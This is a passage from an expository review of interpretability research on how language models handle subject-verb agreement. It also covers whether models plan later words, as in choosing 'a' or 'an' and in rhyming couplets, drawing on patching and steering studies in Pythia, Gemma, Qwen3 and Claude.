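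In sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles", the model's accuracy was 50 per cent. The five words from "farmer" to "smiles" just fit the window, but that exact sequence is so rare that the model predicts the verb from only the last word or two before it. It therefore picks the same verb form for one farmer as for several. Half of the test sentences have singular subjects and half plural, so it is right half the time.

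*BLiMP* (2019), by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, tested models on a larger set of minimal pairs. On agreement, a 5-gram model trained on about three billion words scored 60.3 per cent, the large version of GPT-2 scored 89.0 per cent, and individual people scored 90.9 per cent. Attractors lowered GPT-2's accuracy too, by 22 points.

Linzen and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language network, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural from only the common nouns before it. Even this crude method had an error rate of only 4.2 per cent on Wikipedia sentences, so the better evidence for a grammatical variable has to come from the model's components.

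### Finding candidate neurons

Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons, and each could matter at any of the five positions in "The keys to the cabinet". Activation patching could test all 655,360 combinations, but it would need a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution patching is a fast approximation:

estimated effect = (activation on the source sentence − activation on the base sentence) × slope of G

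The slope is the rate at which the agreement gap G changes with that neuron's activation. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all neurons at once. Recording the activations takes two forward passes, so the method needs three passes in total instead of hundreds of thousands.

Estimates based on a slope can be wrong because a slope describes tiny changes, whereas patching often makes large ones. Pythia's neurons use an activation function called GELU, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = −1, the output is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08. Based on this slope, raising x to 2 should lower the output by 0.25, but the output rises by 2.11. Such errors accumulate over many layers.

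Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, computes the slopes on a simplified copy of the network. The copy fixes the multiplier in each activation function, the scaling factor in each normalisation step, and the attention weights at their values on the current input. Only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so a slope in the copy is the same for small and large changes. In the GELU example, the fixed multiplier is 0.16 and the predicted change is +0.48, which is still much too small but has the right sign.

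Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with actual activation patching on 100 prompts about who gives an object to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and relevance patching requires researchers to choose suitable simplifications for each architecture.

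*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to single neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the rest were held at their average activations. This circuit was as compact as one built from sparse-autoencoder features.

For pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues used a slightly different score, the neuron's activation on the base sentence times the slope of G. A positive score suggests that the neuron pushes towards the correct verb. They used the ranking only to choose candidates, which they then tested by ablation and patching. The choice of score mattered little, since all 18 neurons in their final circuit are among the top 35 under this score, under a version that lets effects pass through later MLP layers, and under a slower method that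 averages slopes over eight intermediate steps.

### From subject to verb in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues built sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors" from 16 subjects and six prepositions. The model had to choose between singular verbs ("is", "was" and "has") and plural ones ("are", "were" and "have"). The researchers used 400 pairs to find the circuit and 192 others to evaluate it. They number layers and heads from zero, so the model's last layer is layer 15.

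The first part of the circuit consists of ten neurons in layers 1 to 12, which act at the subject. In tests on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 verbs, adjectives and other words, neuron 5060 of layer 9 has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns. The other nine have the same profile. None of them activates specifically for singular nouns, so this part of the circuit represents singular only as the absence of plural. The plural subjects in the templates all end in -s, but each is a single token, so the model has no direct access to its letters. It has to learn from usage that "guards" and "doctors" are both plural.

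These neurons seem to amplify an existing signal. When Yao and colleagues replaced the output of the entire layer-0 MLP at the subject with its average, the prediction error on the verb rose by 0.82 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Doing the same to layer 5 changed almost nothing. They suggest that layer 0 may construct the number signal, but this result is only a hint because averaging out layer 0 does widespread damage. Layer 0 is also where Chang and Bergen found the largest share of the bigram weights.

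The second part is a single attention head, head 7 of layer 13, which carries the signal to "doctors", where the model predicts the verb. The head's contribution there starts as a vector of 256 numbers. To see how many of these dimensions matter, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a procedure that learns which direction v in the vector has the greatest influence on the verb. It replaces only the component along v:

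patched output = x_base + (v · x_source − v · x_base) × v

where x_base and x_source are the head's vectors for the two sentences of a pair. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the base sentence. One direction captured essentially the head's whole effect on agreement, which means that as far as the verb is concerned, the head transmits a single number.

Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 make up the third part. Neuron 1160 of layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. It raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". Neuron 4146 in the same layer does the opposite after singular subjects, and a third neuron adds to its effect. The remaining five push towards the wrong verb. Four are active after plural subjects and one after singular ones. Replacing the activations of all five with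 their averages widens the agreement gap by about 25 per cent. Yao and colleagues kept these five in the circuit because they belong to the model's mechanism, but they do not explain why the model has them.

### How much of the agreement the circuit carries

The gap G is +3.48 on base sentences and −3.48 on source sentences. The table gives G after ablation and after patching, for the circuit and for larger and smaller sets of components. The "whole route" is the head plus every neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the verb position, the same layers and positions as the circuit's neurons.

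| Components changed | G after ablation | Necessity | G after patching | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole route: 114,688 neurons and the head | +0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| Circuit: 18 neurons and the head | +0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| The head alone | +1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| One direction in the head's output | +1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions of that output | +3.64 | −4.5% | +3.71 | −3.3% |

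The circuit contains roughly one in 6,400 of the whole route's neurons but has about 94 per cent of its effect on either measure. The last two rows are the best evidence for a variable in the strict sense. If the head passed on the noun's identity and later layers computed its number, swapping one direction would probably not be enough to switch the verb, and the other 255 dimensions would matter.

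### Other sentences, other words and an adverb

A circuit found with one kind of sentence might work only for that kind. Yao and colleagues tested the same 18 neurons and head on sentences with relative clauses. For the type "The guard that liked the doctor", necessity was 86 per cent and sufficiency 89 per cent. For "The guard that the doctor liked", the figures were 76 and 80 per cent. The noun inside the clause was always singular in both types, so only the plural subjects had an attractor after them.

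They also took 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a counterpart to each with the opposite grammatical number. One begins "The levels of ionizing radiation on Io, Europa, and Ganymede". Necessity was 73 per cent and sufficiency 82 per cent, close to the results for the artificial sentences.

Tests with new words more directly address the possibility that the model relies on many separate associations. Sufficiency was 82 per cent with 13 subjects not used in the search, such as "lawyer" and "nurse", and 85 per cent with 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run". The signal also carries over between constructions. When the researchers took the circuit's activations from a sentence with a relative clause and put them into a sentence with a prepositional phrase and a subject of the opposite number, sufficiency was 95 to 97 per cent. Activations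 from simple two-word subjects such as "The guards" worked less well as replacements, at 59 per cent. Even so, a store of noun-verb associations would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because the researchers used neither the new verbs nor the sentences that supplied the activations to choose the components.

The circuit fails in one simple case. If an adverb follows the second noun, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency drops to 42 per cent. The model itself handles these sentences well, with a gap of +3.70, slightly larger than usual. After patching, the gap is +0.56, so the model still favours the original verb form. Other changes to the sentence, including extra adjectives and an opening phrase, left sufficiency between 81 and 88 per cent. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons near the end of the circuit work only when the model predicts a verb directly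 after a noun. If so, the model may have one signal for number and several mechanisms that read it in different contexts. They have not yet tested this explanation, which would involve looking for the neurons that take over after an adverb.

### What the circuit leaves out

With the circuit ablated, the correct verb is still about twice as probable as the incorrect one, so some information about number takes other routes. One is head 2 of layer 15. The lower of its individual necessity and sufficiency scores is about 14 per cent. Information about number also passes through the preposition. Head 7 of layer 13 gets about half as much of its signal from the preposition as from the subject, so earlier components must already have copied the subject's number to a word like "near". Neurons at the preposition help to process this information, but the circuit does not include them.

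Within the chosen route, the other neurons matter little. Yao and colleagues replaced all their activations with values from randomly chosen sentences. The average gap was +3.68 when the replacement sentence had a subject of the same number and +3.54 when it had one of the opposite number. This supports the choice of the 18 neurons, but only for the positions and layers the researchers had chosen to examine.

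Yao and colleagues also assembled the circuit partly by hand. They began with 21 neurons, some chosen for their high relevance ranking and others because their output pointed along a number direction they had found earlier. They then dropped the three whose removal made the least difference. They acknowledge that this took several judgement calls and that a better or smaller circuit may exist. Hand selection could make the mechanism look tidier than it is, but it is less likely to explain the high scores, which come from separate test sentences and hold up with new words.

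A more serious gap is how the model identifies the subject. Linzen and colleagues observed that agreement requires a model to do this as well as to represent number. The circuit explains how the number of "guard" reaches the verb, but not how the head comes to carry that number instead of the number of "doctors". The head can't just be copying the number of the first noun. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office", yet the model agrees with "guard" and the circuit's sufficiency is 85 per cent. The errors that remain in the fully trained model occur in sentences with attractors, so whatever selects the subject sometimes fails.

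### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia's developers saved copies of their models throughout training, so researchers can follow a circuit as it forms. Yao and colleagues studied pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m, each with a different random starting point (seed). Training lasted 143,000 steps. The team counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both.

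Up to step 512, every model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and none got even 2 per cent of pairs right. A model that had learned only that "is" is more common than "are" would do the same. By step 2,000, pythia-1b was right on 99.0 per cent of pairs, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9 per cent. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen a little, to 94.8 per cent for pythia-1b and a median of 91.7 per cent for the smaller models.

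The components behind this fairly steady performance changed a great deal, as the next table shows for pythia-1b. The second column gives the approximate number of top-ranked neurons at the subject that together reach at least 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. The other columns give the lower of the two scores for each head.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
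|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | below 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The model learned agreement with a diffuse set of neurons and two heads in the last layer, but later relied mostly on far fewer neurons and a head that had contributed almost nothing at first. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final one. Yao and colleagues traced the connections and found that the important neurons had gradually switched from the old head to the new one.

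The ten smaller models changed similarly. They needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons at step 2,000, but by the end eight of them needed between 6 and 58. The most important head changed in six models, and none kept the same top three heads.

The remaining two had sudden jumps in their training loss, and the number of neurons rose again in both. One kept its agreement ability even though none of the 12 neurons it had relied on at step 50,000 were in the final set of 30. The other partly lost the ability and relearned it, but still needed 255 neurons when training ended. Correct agreement evidently does not depend on particular neurons or on one best arrangement of them, since models can achieve it in different ways and later change how they do so.

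The count shrinks sharply, but it covers only neurons at the subject. Over the same period, the highest relevance score at the preposition in pythia-1b rose from 0.0015 to 0.24, so some of the computation may have moved there. At a stricter threshold of 70 per cent, the number of subject neurons in pythia-1b also rose again at the end of training, probably because the final circuit depends more on neurons at the verb.

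Yao and colleagues compare the trend to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces memorisation with a more general solution. They suggest that the early circuit serves as a scaffold for the later, more specialised one. If the hundreds of early neurons each responded to a few particular nouns, the early mechanism would fit the statistical view and the later one the grammatical view. The counts alone cannot show whether they did, and Yao and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

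### The number direction in Gemma 2B

Before the Pythia-1b result, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) had found a single direction for number in Google's Gemma 2B, using sentences in which a relative clause separates subject and verb. The most important head in Gemma 2B is also head 7 of layer 13, but this is a coincidence, because the two models have different architectures and were trained separately.

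They recorded the head's output at the verb position for many sentences and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the outputs vary most. It cleanly separated singular from plural subjects. Neuron 2069 in the MLP of the same layer reads this signal. Gemma's neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so this one neuron does what several do in pythia-1b. A positive activation promotes "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes "is", "has" and "was". Head 7 of layer 17 in Gemma works against agreement.

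The most important head in Gemma attends broadly to the text rather than concentrating on the subject, while the second most important head attends to the subject noun. Patching showed that the word "that" and the verb of the relative clause receive information from the subject in the middle layers, and the main head could get it from those words. In pythia-1b, the preposition seems to play a similar role. In both models, an attention map alone would not fully show where the grammatical number comes from.

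The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Spanish. The same head and many of the same neurons were important in Spanish sentences, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had computed from English to the head's output while the model processed Spanish. Adding the direction switched the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. Apart from the verbs, the most likely next tokens stayed mostly the same. A table of English word pairs could not have this effect, because it would have no entries for Spanish verbs. The direction must represent something more abstract, at least across these two languages.

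They found the same arrangement in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, each with a different leading head. Steering was less effective in Gemma 2 2B, where it fully reversed the preference for plural verbs but only weakened the preference for singular ones. All three models come from one developer. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, have since reported that agreement heads partly overlap among 29 languages, in models from five families.

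### A less compact circuit in GPT-2

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, reached a less tidy result with GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. The model had to choose "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob", and the task included variations in tense, negation and other properties. Africa ranked the heads by their effect and added them to a circuit one at a time if they improved accuracy. The method replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's output on a random prompt.

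For a single name, a circuit of 12 heads was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the whole model. For plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads was right only 53 per cent of the time, close to guessing, while the whole model reached 88 per cent. For all the variations combined, the circuit grew to 125 heads but was right only 80 per cent of the time, while the whole model made no errors.

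These numbers can't be compared directly with those of Yao and colleagues because the methods differ too much, and they may not mean that agreement is spread over most of the network. Africa looked only at attention heads, so the circuit could not include any neurons that detect plurals or select verb forms. The test is also harsher, because a head that carries grammatical number may work well in an intact model but fail when more than a hundred other heads are producing output from unrelated prompts. Africa warns that adding heads one by one can miss those that help only in combination, and that some of the chosen heads may just attend to the first word. Several settings also test other knowledge along with agreement, such as the form of an irregular verb.

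The plural sentences still pose a problem that the Pythia templates avoid. In "Alice and Bob", neither name is plural, so a neuron that responds to plural nouns has nothing to detect, and the model has to derive the plural from the "and" that joins them. Checking whether the model then sends this result through the same head and along the same direction as the plural of "guards" would be a demanding test of the idea that models have one variable for number.

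## The case that models choose words with later words in view

Unlike verb agreement, which depends on a subject the model has already read, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word it has not yet written. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic researcher gives the example of the company's model, Claude, answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". The researcher describes this as planning on a very small scale.

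Training rewards a model for predicting the correct article. If the next word is "a" or "an", the ideal probability of "an" is the combined probability of all the possible following words that begin with a vowel sound. A model could estimate this by first working out which words are likely to follow, or it could learn directly that phrases like "handles financial records" tend to come before "an". According to the third view of local patterns, at least some models work out the later word first.

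### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. Suppose a prompt has n tokens and the model has an internal representation of a later word t. Forward planning requires that this representation cause the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one token comes between the prompt and t. Backward planning requires that the same representation cause the model to write a context that suits t. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", t is "accountant", k is 2, and the context is the word "an".

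A representation can meet the first condition and fail the second. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" regardless of which city is the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't affect that word.

Decoding a later word from the model's activations meets neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict numbers several steps ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a decoder may itself have learned to reconstruct the property it reports.

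Some researchers still treat decodability as a sign of planning. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models for long series of guesses at people's heights, then fitted regressions to predict later guesses from earlier activations. The fit improved as the series went on, which they interpret as the models keeping more closely to a plan. However, they did not change any activations, and a series that settled into a repetitive pattern would also become easier to predict.

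Hanna and Ameisen tested the difference directly. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. A probe reading the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers of Llama-3-8B. They then replaced all the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually kept its original choice. The wording of the sentences also did little to set up the choice of animal. Many other animals would fit in "a small, curious fox darted into the garage".

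### From "financial records" to "an"

For the article task, Hanna and Ameisen wrote descriptions of 458 professions and objects, of which 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they report recall separately for each article. All five Qwen3 models in the main comparison, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had more than 80 per cent recall for "a". The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and only the 14B model exceeded 80 per cent recall for it.

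When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smallest models often followed it with the intended noun, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the smaller models' failures.

In the 14B model, the circuit for the accountant prompt starts from the words about financial records. At the word "is", these activate features for accounting, which activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, and those activate features that promote "an". The accounting features also respond to the topic in ordinary text, so they don't seem to be specific to planning.

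To test the circuit, the researchers automatically classed a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely in examples the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely in examples the model had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

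Both interventions affected almost only the "an" examples. This fits the statistical view of "a", which a model can produce without considering the noun because it is the more common article. The planning features matter when the noun requires "an" instead. In the 4B and 8B models, far fewer planning features were active when the model wrongly wrote "a" than when it correctly wrote "an".

The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through other features, such as those that promote "an" itself. A simpler explanation would be that their output vectors happen to point partly in the direction of "an" and so raise its score directly. The model would then need only a general mechanism that promotes both articles, and the noun's features would decide between them. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which leaves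 only the direct effect. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. When the researchers boosted the same features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put an article before it.

A model might also store "an accountant" as a single long word. To address this, Hanna and Ameisen used sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" before "1". Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters always chose "is" correctly, while the smallest wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb. Features for "1" contributed to "is" much as the "accountant" features contributed to "an". It is less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog" as one unit, but "there is 1" is a common enough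 phrase that the objection still has some force.

The mechanism does not extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the noun's gender determines "el" or "la", no Qwen3 model produced "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it, and changing the planning features had little effect. The models had few of these features, and they responded to the English word for the object, which has no gender. In Chinese, numbers need a measure word that fits the noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". Swapping planning features between ten sentences produced the other sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, depending mostly on the size of the model. About half of that effect was direct, so the simpler explanation fits this case better.

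### The sound of a word the model has not written

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on how the next word sounds, which its tokens don't directly show. The first letter is not a reliable guide, since English has "an hour" and "a university". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for information about this sound in the token embeddings of three models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on about 9,000 words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "unique". It correctly classified all 41 exceptions in the Llama model, 39 of 41 in the Qwen model and 49 of 50 in the Gemma model. After they removed the classifier's direction from every embedding, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

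To find out whether the models use this direction, they invented words. They drew a random embedding z that resembled those of real words, removed its component along d, and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z − (z · d) d + α d

They put the invented word into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", asked for an English translation, and compared the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". All three models strongly preferred "a" when α was set to the average for words that begin with a consonant. They preferred "an", though less strongly, when α was set to the average for words that begin with a vowel. The models could not have memorised which article goes with an invented word. Kim and Lee also found that, at the position where the model chooses the article, it predicts the coming word and uses that word's sound.

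These models are about as small as the Qwen3 models that always wrote "a". The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A translation prompt already contains the noun, so the model only has to retrieve it early, whereas in the accountant task it also has to work out the noun from a description.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, also found an effect on articles in small models. They used pairs of answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the models from one to the other at a single position near the end of the question. In all 23 models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering towards the other noun also shifted the choice of article. Something near the end of the question therefore influences the article, but it may not be the noun. Questions answered by "eye" also lead to "an", so the steering vector could contain a separate preference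 for "an".

Their experiment with verbs partly avoids that problem. For "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", steering Gemma 3 27B towards an answer of 1 made it continue "Now there" with "is" in 93 per cent of cases and give the number as 1 in 58 per cent. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered 1, so the steering had changed the number as well as the verb. But this was one of the more responsive prompts, and across all test questions, steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb in about 9 per cent of cases and the number in about 9 per cent. Steering from 1 to 3 produced "are" in 53 per cent of cases but never the number 3, which looks more like an effect on the verb alone.

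### The rabbit couplet

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead. Rhyme allows a longer test, because the rhyming word comes at the end of the line, after the model has written the rest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with the rhyme affecting its choice of words only when it reached the last one.

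Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, the line break before the second line. Information about the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green" at each position in the prompt in turn. The last word of the second line changed only when they did this at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time, even when the word did not rhyme. For example, with "green" added, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

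This is good evidence for both forward and backward planning in the examples shown. It is less clear how often Haiku plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their transcoder, which had 30 million features, missed some of the plans. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot check which explanation is right, since neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

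### Rhyme in open models

Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen3 models to complete 985 couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, mostly through a circuit that acts late in the second line. The model shows little sign of a plan when it starts that line. Towards the end, features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention back to the last word of the first line, and attention heads copy features for that word's sound. Multiplying the near-the-end features by five early in the line made the larger models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

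The researchers then steered the models by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those of another rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, so they do a limited kind of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line changed too, but not in a way that clearly suited the new rhyme. With the steering still on, the 14B model was about as likely to end with the new rhyme whether it had written the middle words with or without steering.

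Some short phrases were exceptions. In a few couplets, the model used a feature for a specific word, such as "night", just before writing "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in stories, Qwen3 14B sometimes wrote a suitable phrase such as "a recurring dream", but only about 10 per cent of its outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to fit it.

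In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for where the rhyme takes effect. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. These probes did far better than a probe predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than a guess based on word frequency. Probes also predicted the rhyming word better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. The margin was clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and it grew from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B.

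They then took pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and patched the residual stream from one into the other. The next table gives the percentage of lines that switched to the other rhyme when the patch replaced every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
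|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The line break mattered only in Gemma 3 27B, where patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break started to. The rate for a single layer peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33, with a wide confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent because the test used only five pairs of lines. Most of this effect depended on five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break.

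In the other models, a probe can therefore predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, even though replacing all of those activations has almost no effect on the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend to the word before it and pick up information that the model doesn't use later. Gemma 3 12B is the clearest example, since its probes were also better at the line break but patching there never changed the rhyme.

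Maar and colleagues steered models between rhymes such as "-ing" and "-ight" by adding a vector, using the same 23 models as in their question-answering tests. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in some that rhymed poorly without steering. Adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering also changed words in the middle of the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

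To test whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme, the researchers removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. For example, if the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" towards "trick", it should choose a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance. All the models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. Lines steered towards a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their original one.

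Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the rabbit result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the line break made the injected word appear first in the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Patching the full residual stream there, without a transcoder, produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the result holds, not a refutation, because the models are far smaller than Haiku.

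### Where the disagreement comes from

In the models they both tested, Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui found similar effects at the line break, strong in Gemma 3 27B and weak or absent in Qwen3 and Llama. Their main conclusions differ because Maar and colleagues also count the last word of the first line as a place where a model can hold a plan, while Ma and Rui take reliance on that word as a sign that the model has not formed a plan at the line break. Intervening on that word is close to changing the prompt. If the intervention makes a model treat "fright" as "fear" and then rhyme with "fear", the model has used a cue from the previous line, as an agreement circuit does. The claim that all 23 models plan therefore depends on whether the middle of the second line prepares for the rhyme.

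Hanna and Ameisen reach a different conclusion on that point from Maar and colleagues. Differences between the two teams' tests could explain this. The models and the position of the intervention are unlikely to, because both teams studied Qwen3 models and intervened near the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while they compared the two sets of middle words, so a strong push towards the new rhyme could have hidden a small contribution from those words. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which gave the middle words a better chance to show an effect.

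The topic can also affect their test. If a first line about nightfall leads to a second line about darkness, "night" and "light" become likely endings even if the model never planned a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but it may not remove it. The vectors come from lines ending in real words, so they could carry some of those words' meanings along with the sound. The result favours backward planning, but less strongly than the abstract's claim of a "universal mechanism" suggests.

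The teams also differ in what they count as a plan. Haiku's plan was the word "rabbit", which a comparison with a starving animal leads to naturally. The plan in the open models was mostly a sound, such as "-ight", which so many words share that the model may not need to prepare for any particular one. When Maar and colleagues steered towards "night" or "light" specifically, the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard than any of these tests, requiring the planned word to influence every token that leads up to it.

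The models also differ, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. The line break matters in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma from the line break, while the others merge them, but Gemma 3 12B has the same tokenizer as the 27B model and showed no effect. Ma and Rui do not settle why the 27B model is different.

When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, even Gemma 3 27B still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme fairly well. The same was true when they blocked attention only to the last word of the first line. Blocking attention to both disrupted the rhyme, so the model can evidently use either position.

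### What would settle it

A decisive test would separate the plan's effect on the middle of the line from its effect on the last word. Researchers would steer a model towards a specific word, let it write the line, and delete the last word. They would then switch off the steering, replace the first line with a neutral one, and measure the probability of the planned word. They would compare this with the result for a line the model wrote without steering, and for one it wrote while they steered its topic but not its rhyme. They would also need to measure the probability of other words that fit the topic equally well.

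If the planned word became more likely than in either comparison, and its probability rose more than that of those other words, the model would have used the middle of the line to prepare for it. If the word became likely only with the steering on, or its probability rose no more than that of other words on the same topic, the model would have been improvising with a rhyme in memory. None of these teams reports this combination of tests. Running it on Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B, at both the last word and the line break, would show whether the disagreement over the middle words comes from differences between the models or between the methods.

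## Whether the grammar mechanisms follow rules or surface cues

A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" could be following the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, or a surface cue that usually gives the same answer, such as whether the noun before the preposition is singular or plural.

A model that follows a rule should use the same components in statements, questions and relative clauses, and with nouns that rarely or never appeared next to a verb in its training data. If it handles several languages, it should also reuse those components in each language that has the rule. A model that relies on a surface cue should do well only when the cue matches the sentence's structure. Neither prediction is decisive by itself. Reusing the same components doesn't prove that a model follows a grammatical rule, since an induction head works with any words in any language without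 following one. Errors don't prove that a model lacks the rule, since people who know it still sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are".

### Units that respond to ungrammatical sentences

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of reuse. The researchers tested seven open models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, each with 1,000 minimal pairs. They defined a unit as one number in the residual stream after one layer, so Gemma 3 4B, with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, has 87,040 units. For each phenomenon, they recorded the absolute value of every unit at the last token of each sentence and used a t-test to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. They kept the 1 per cent of units with the highest scores, or 870 in Gemma.

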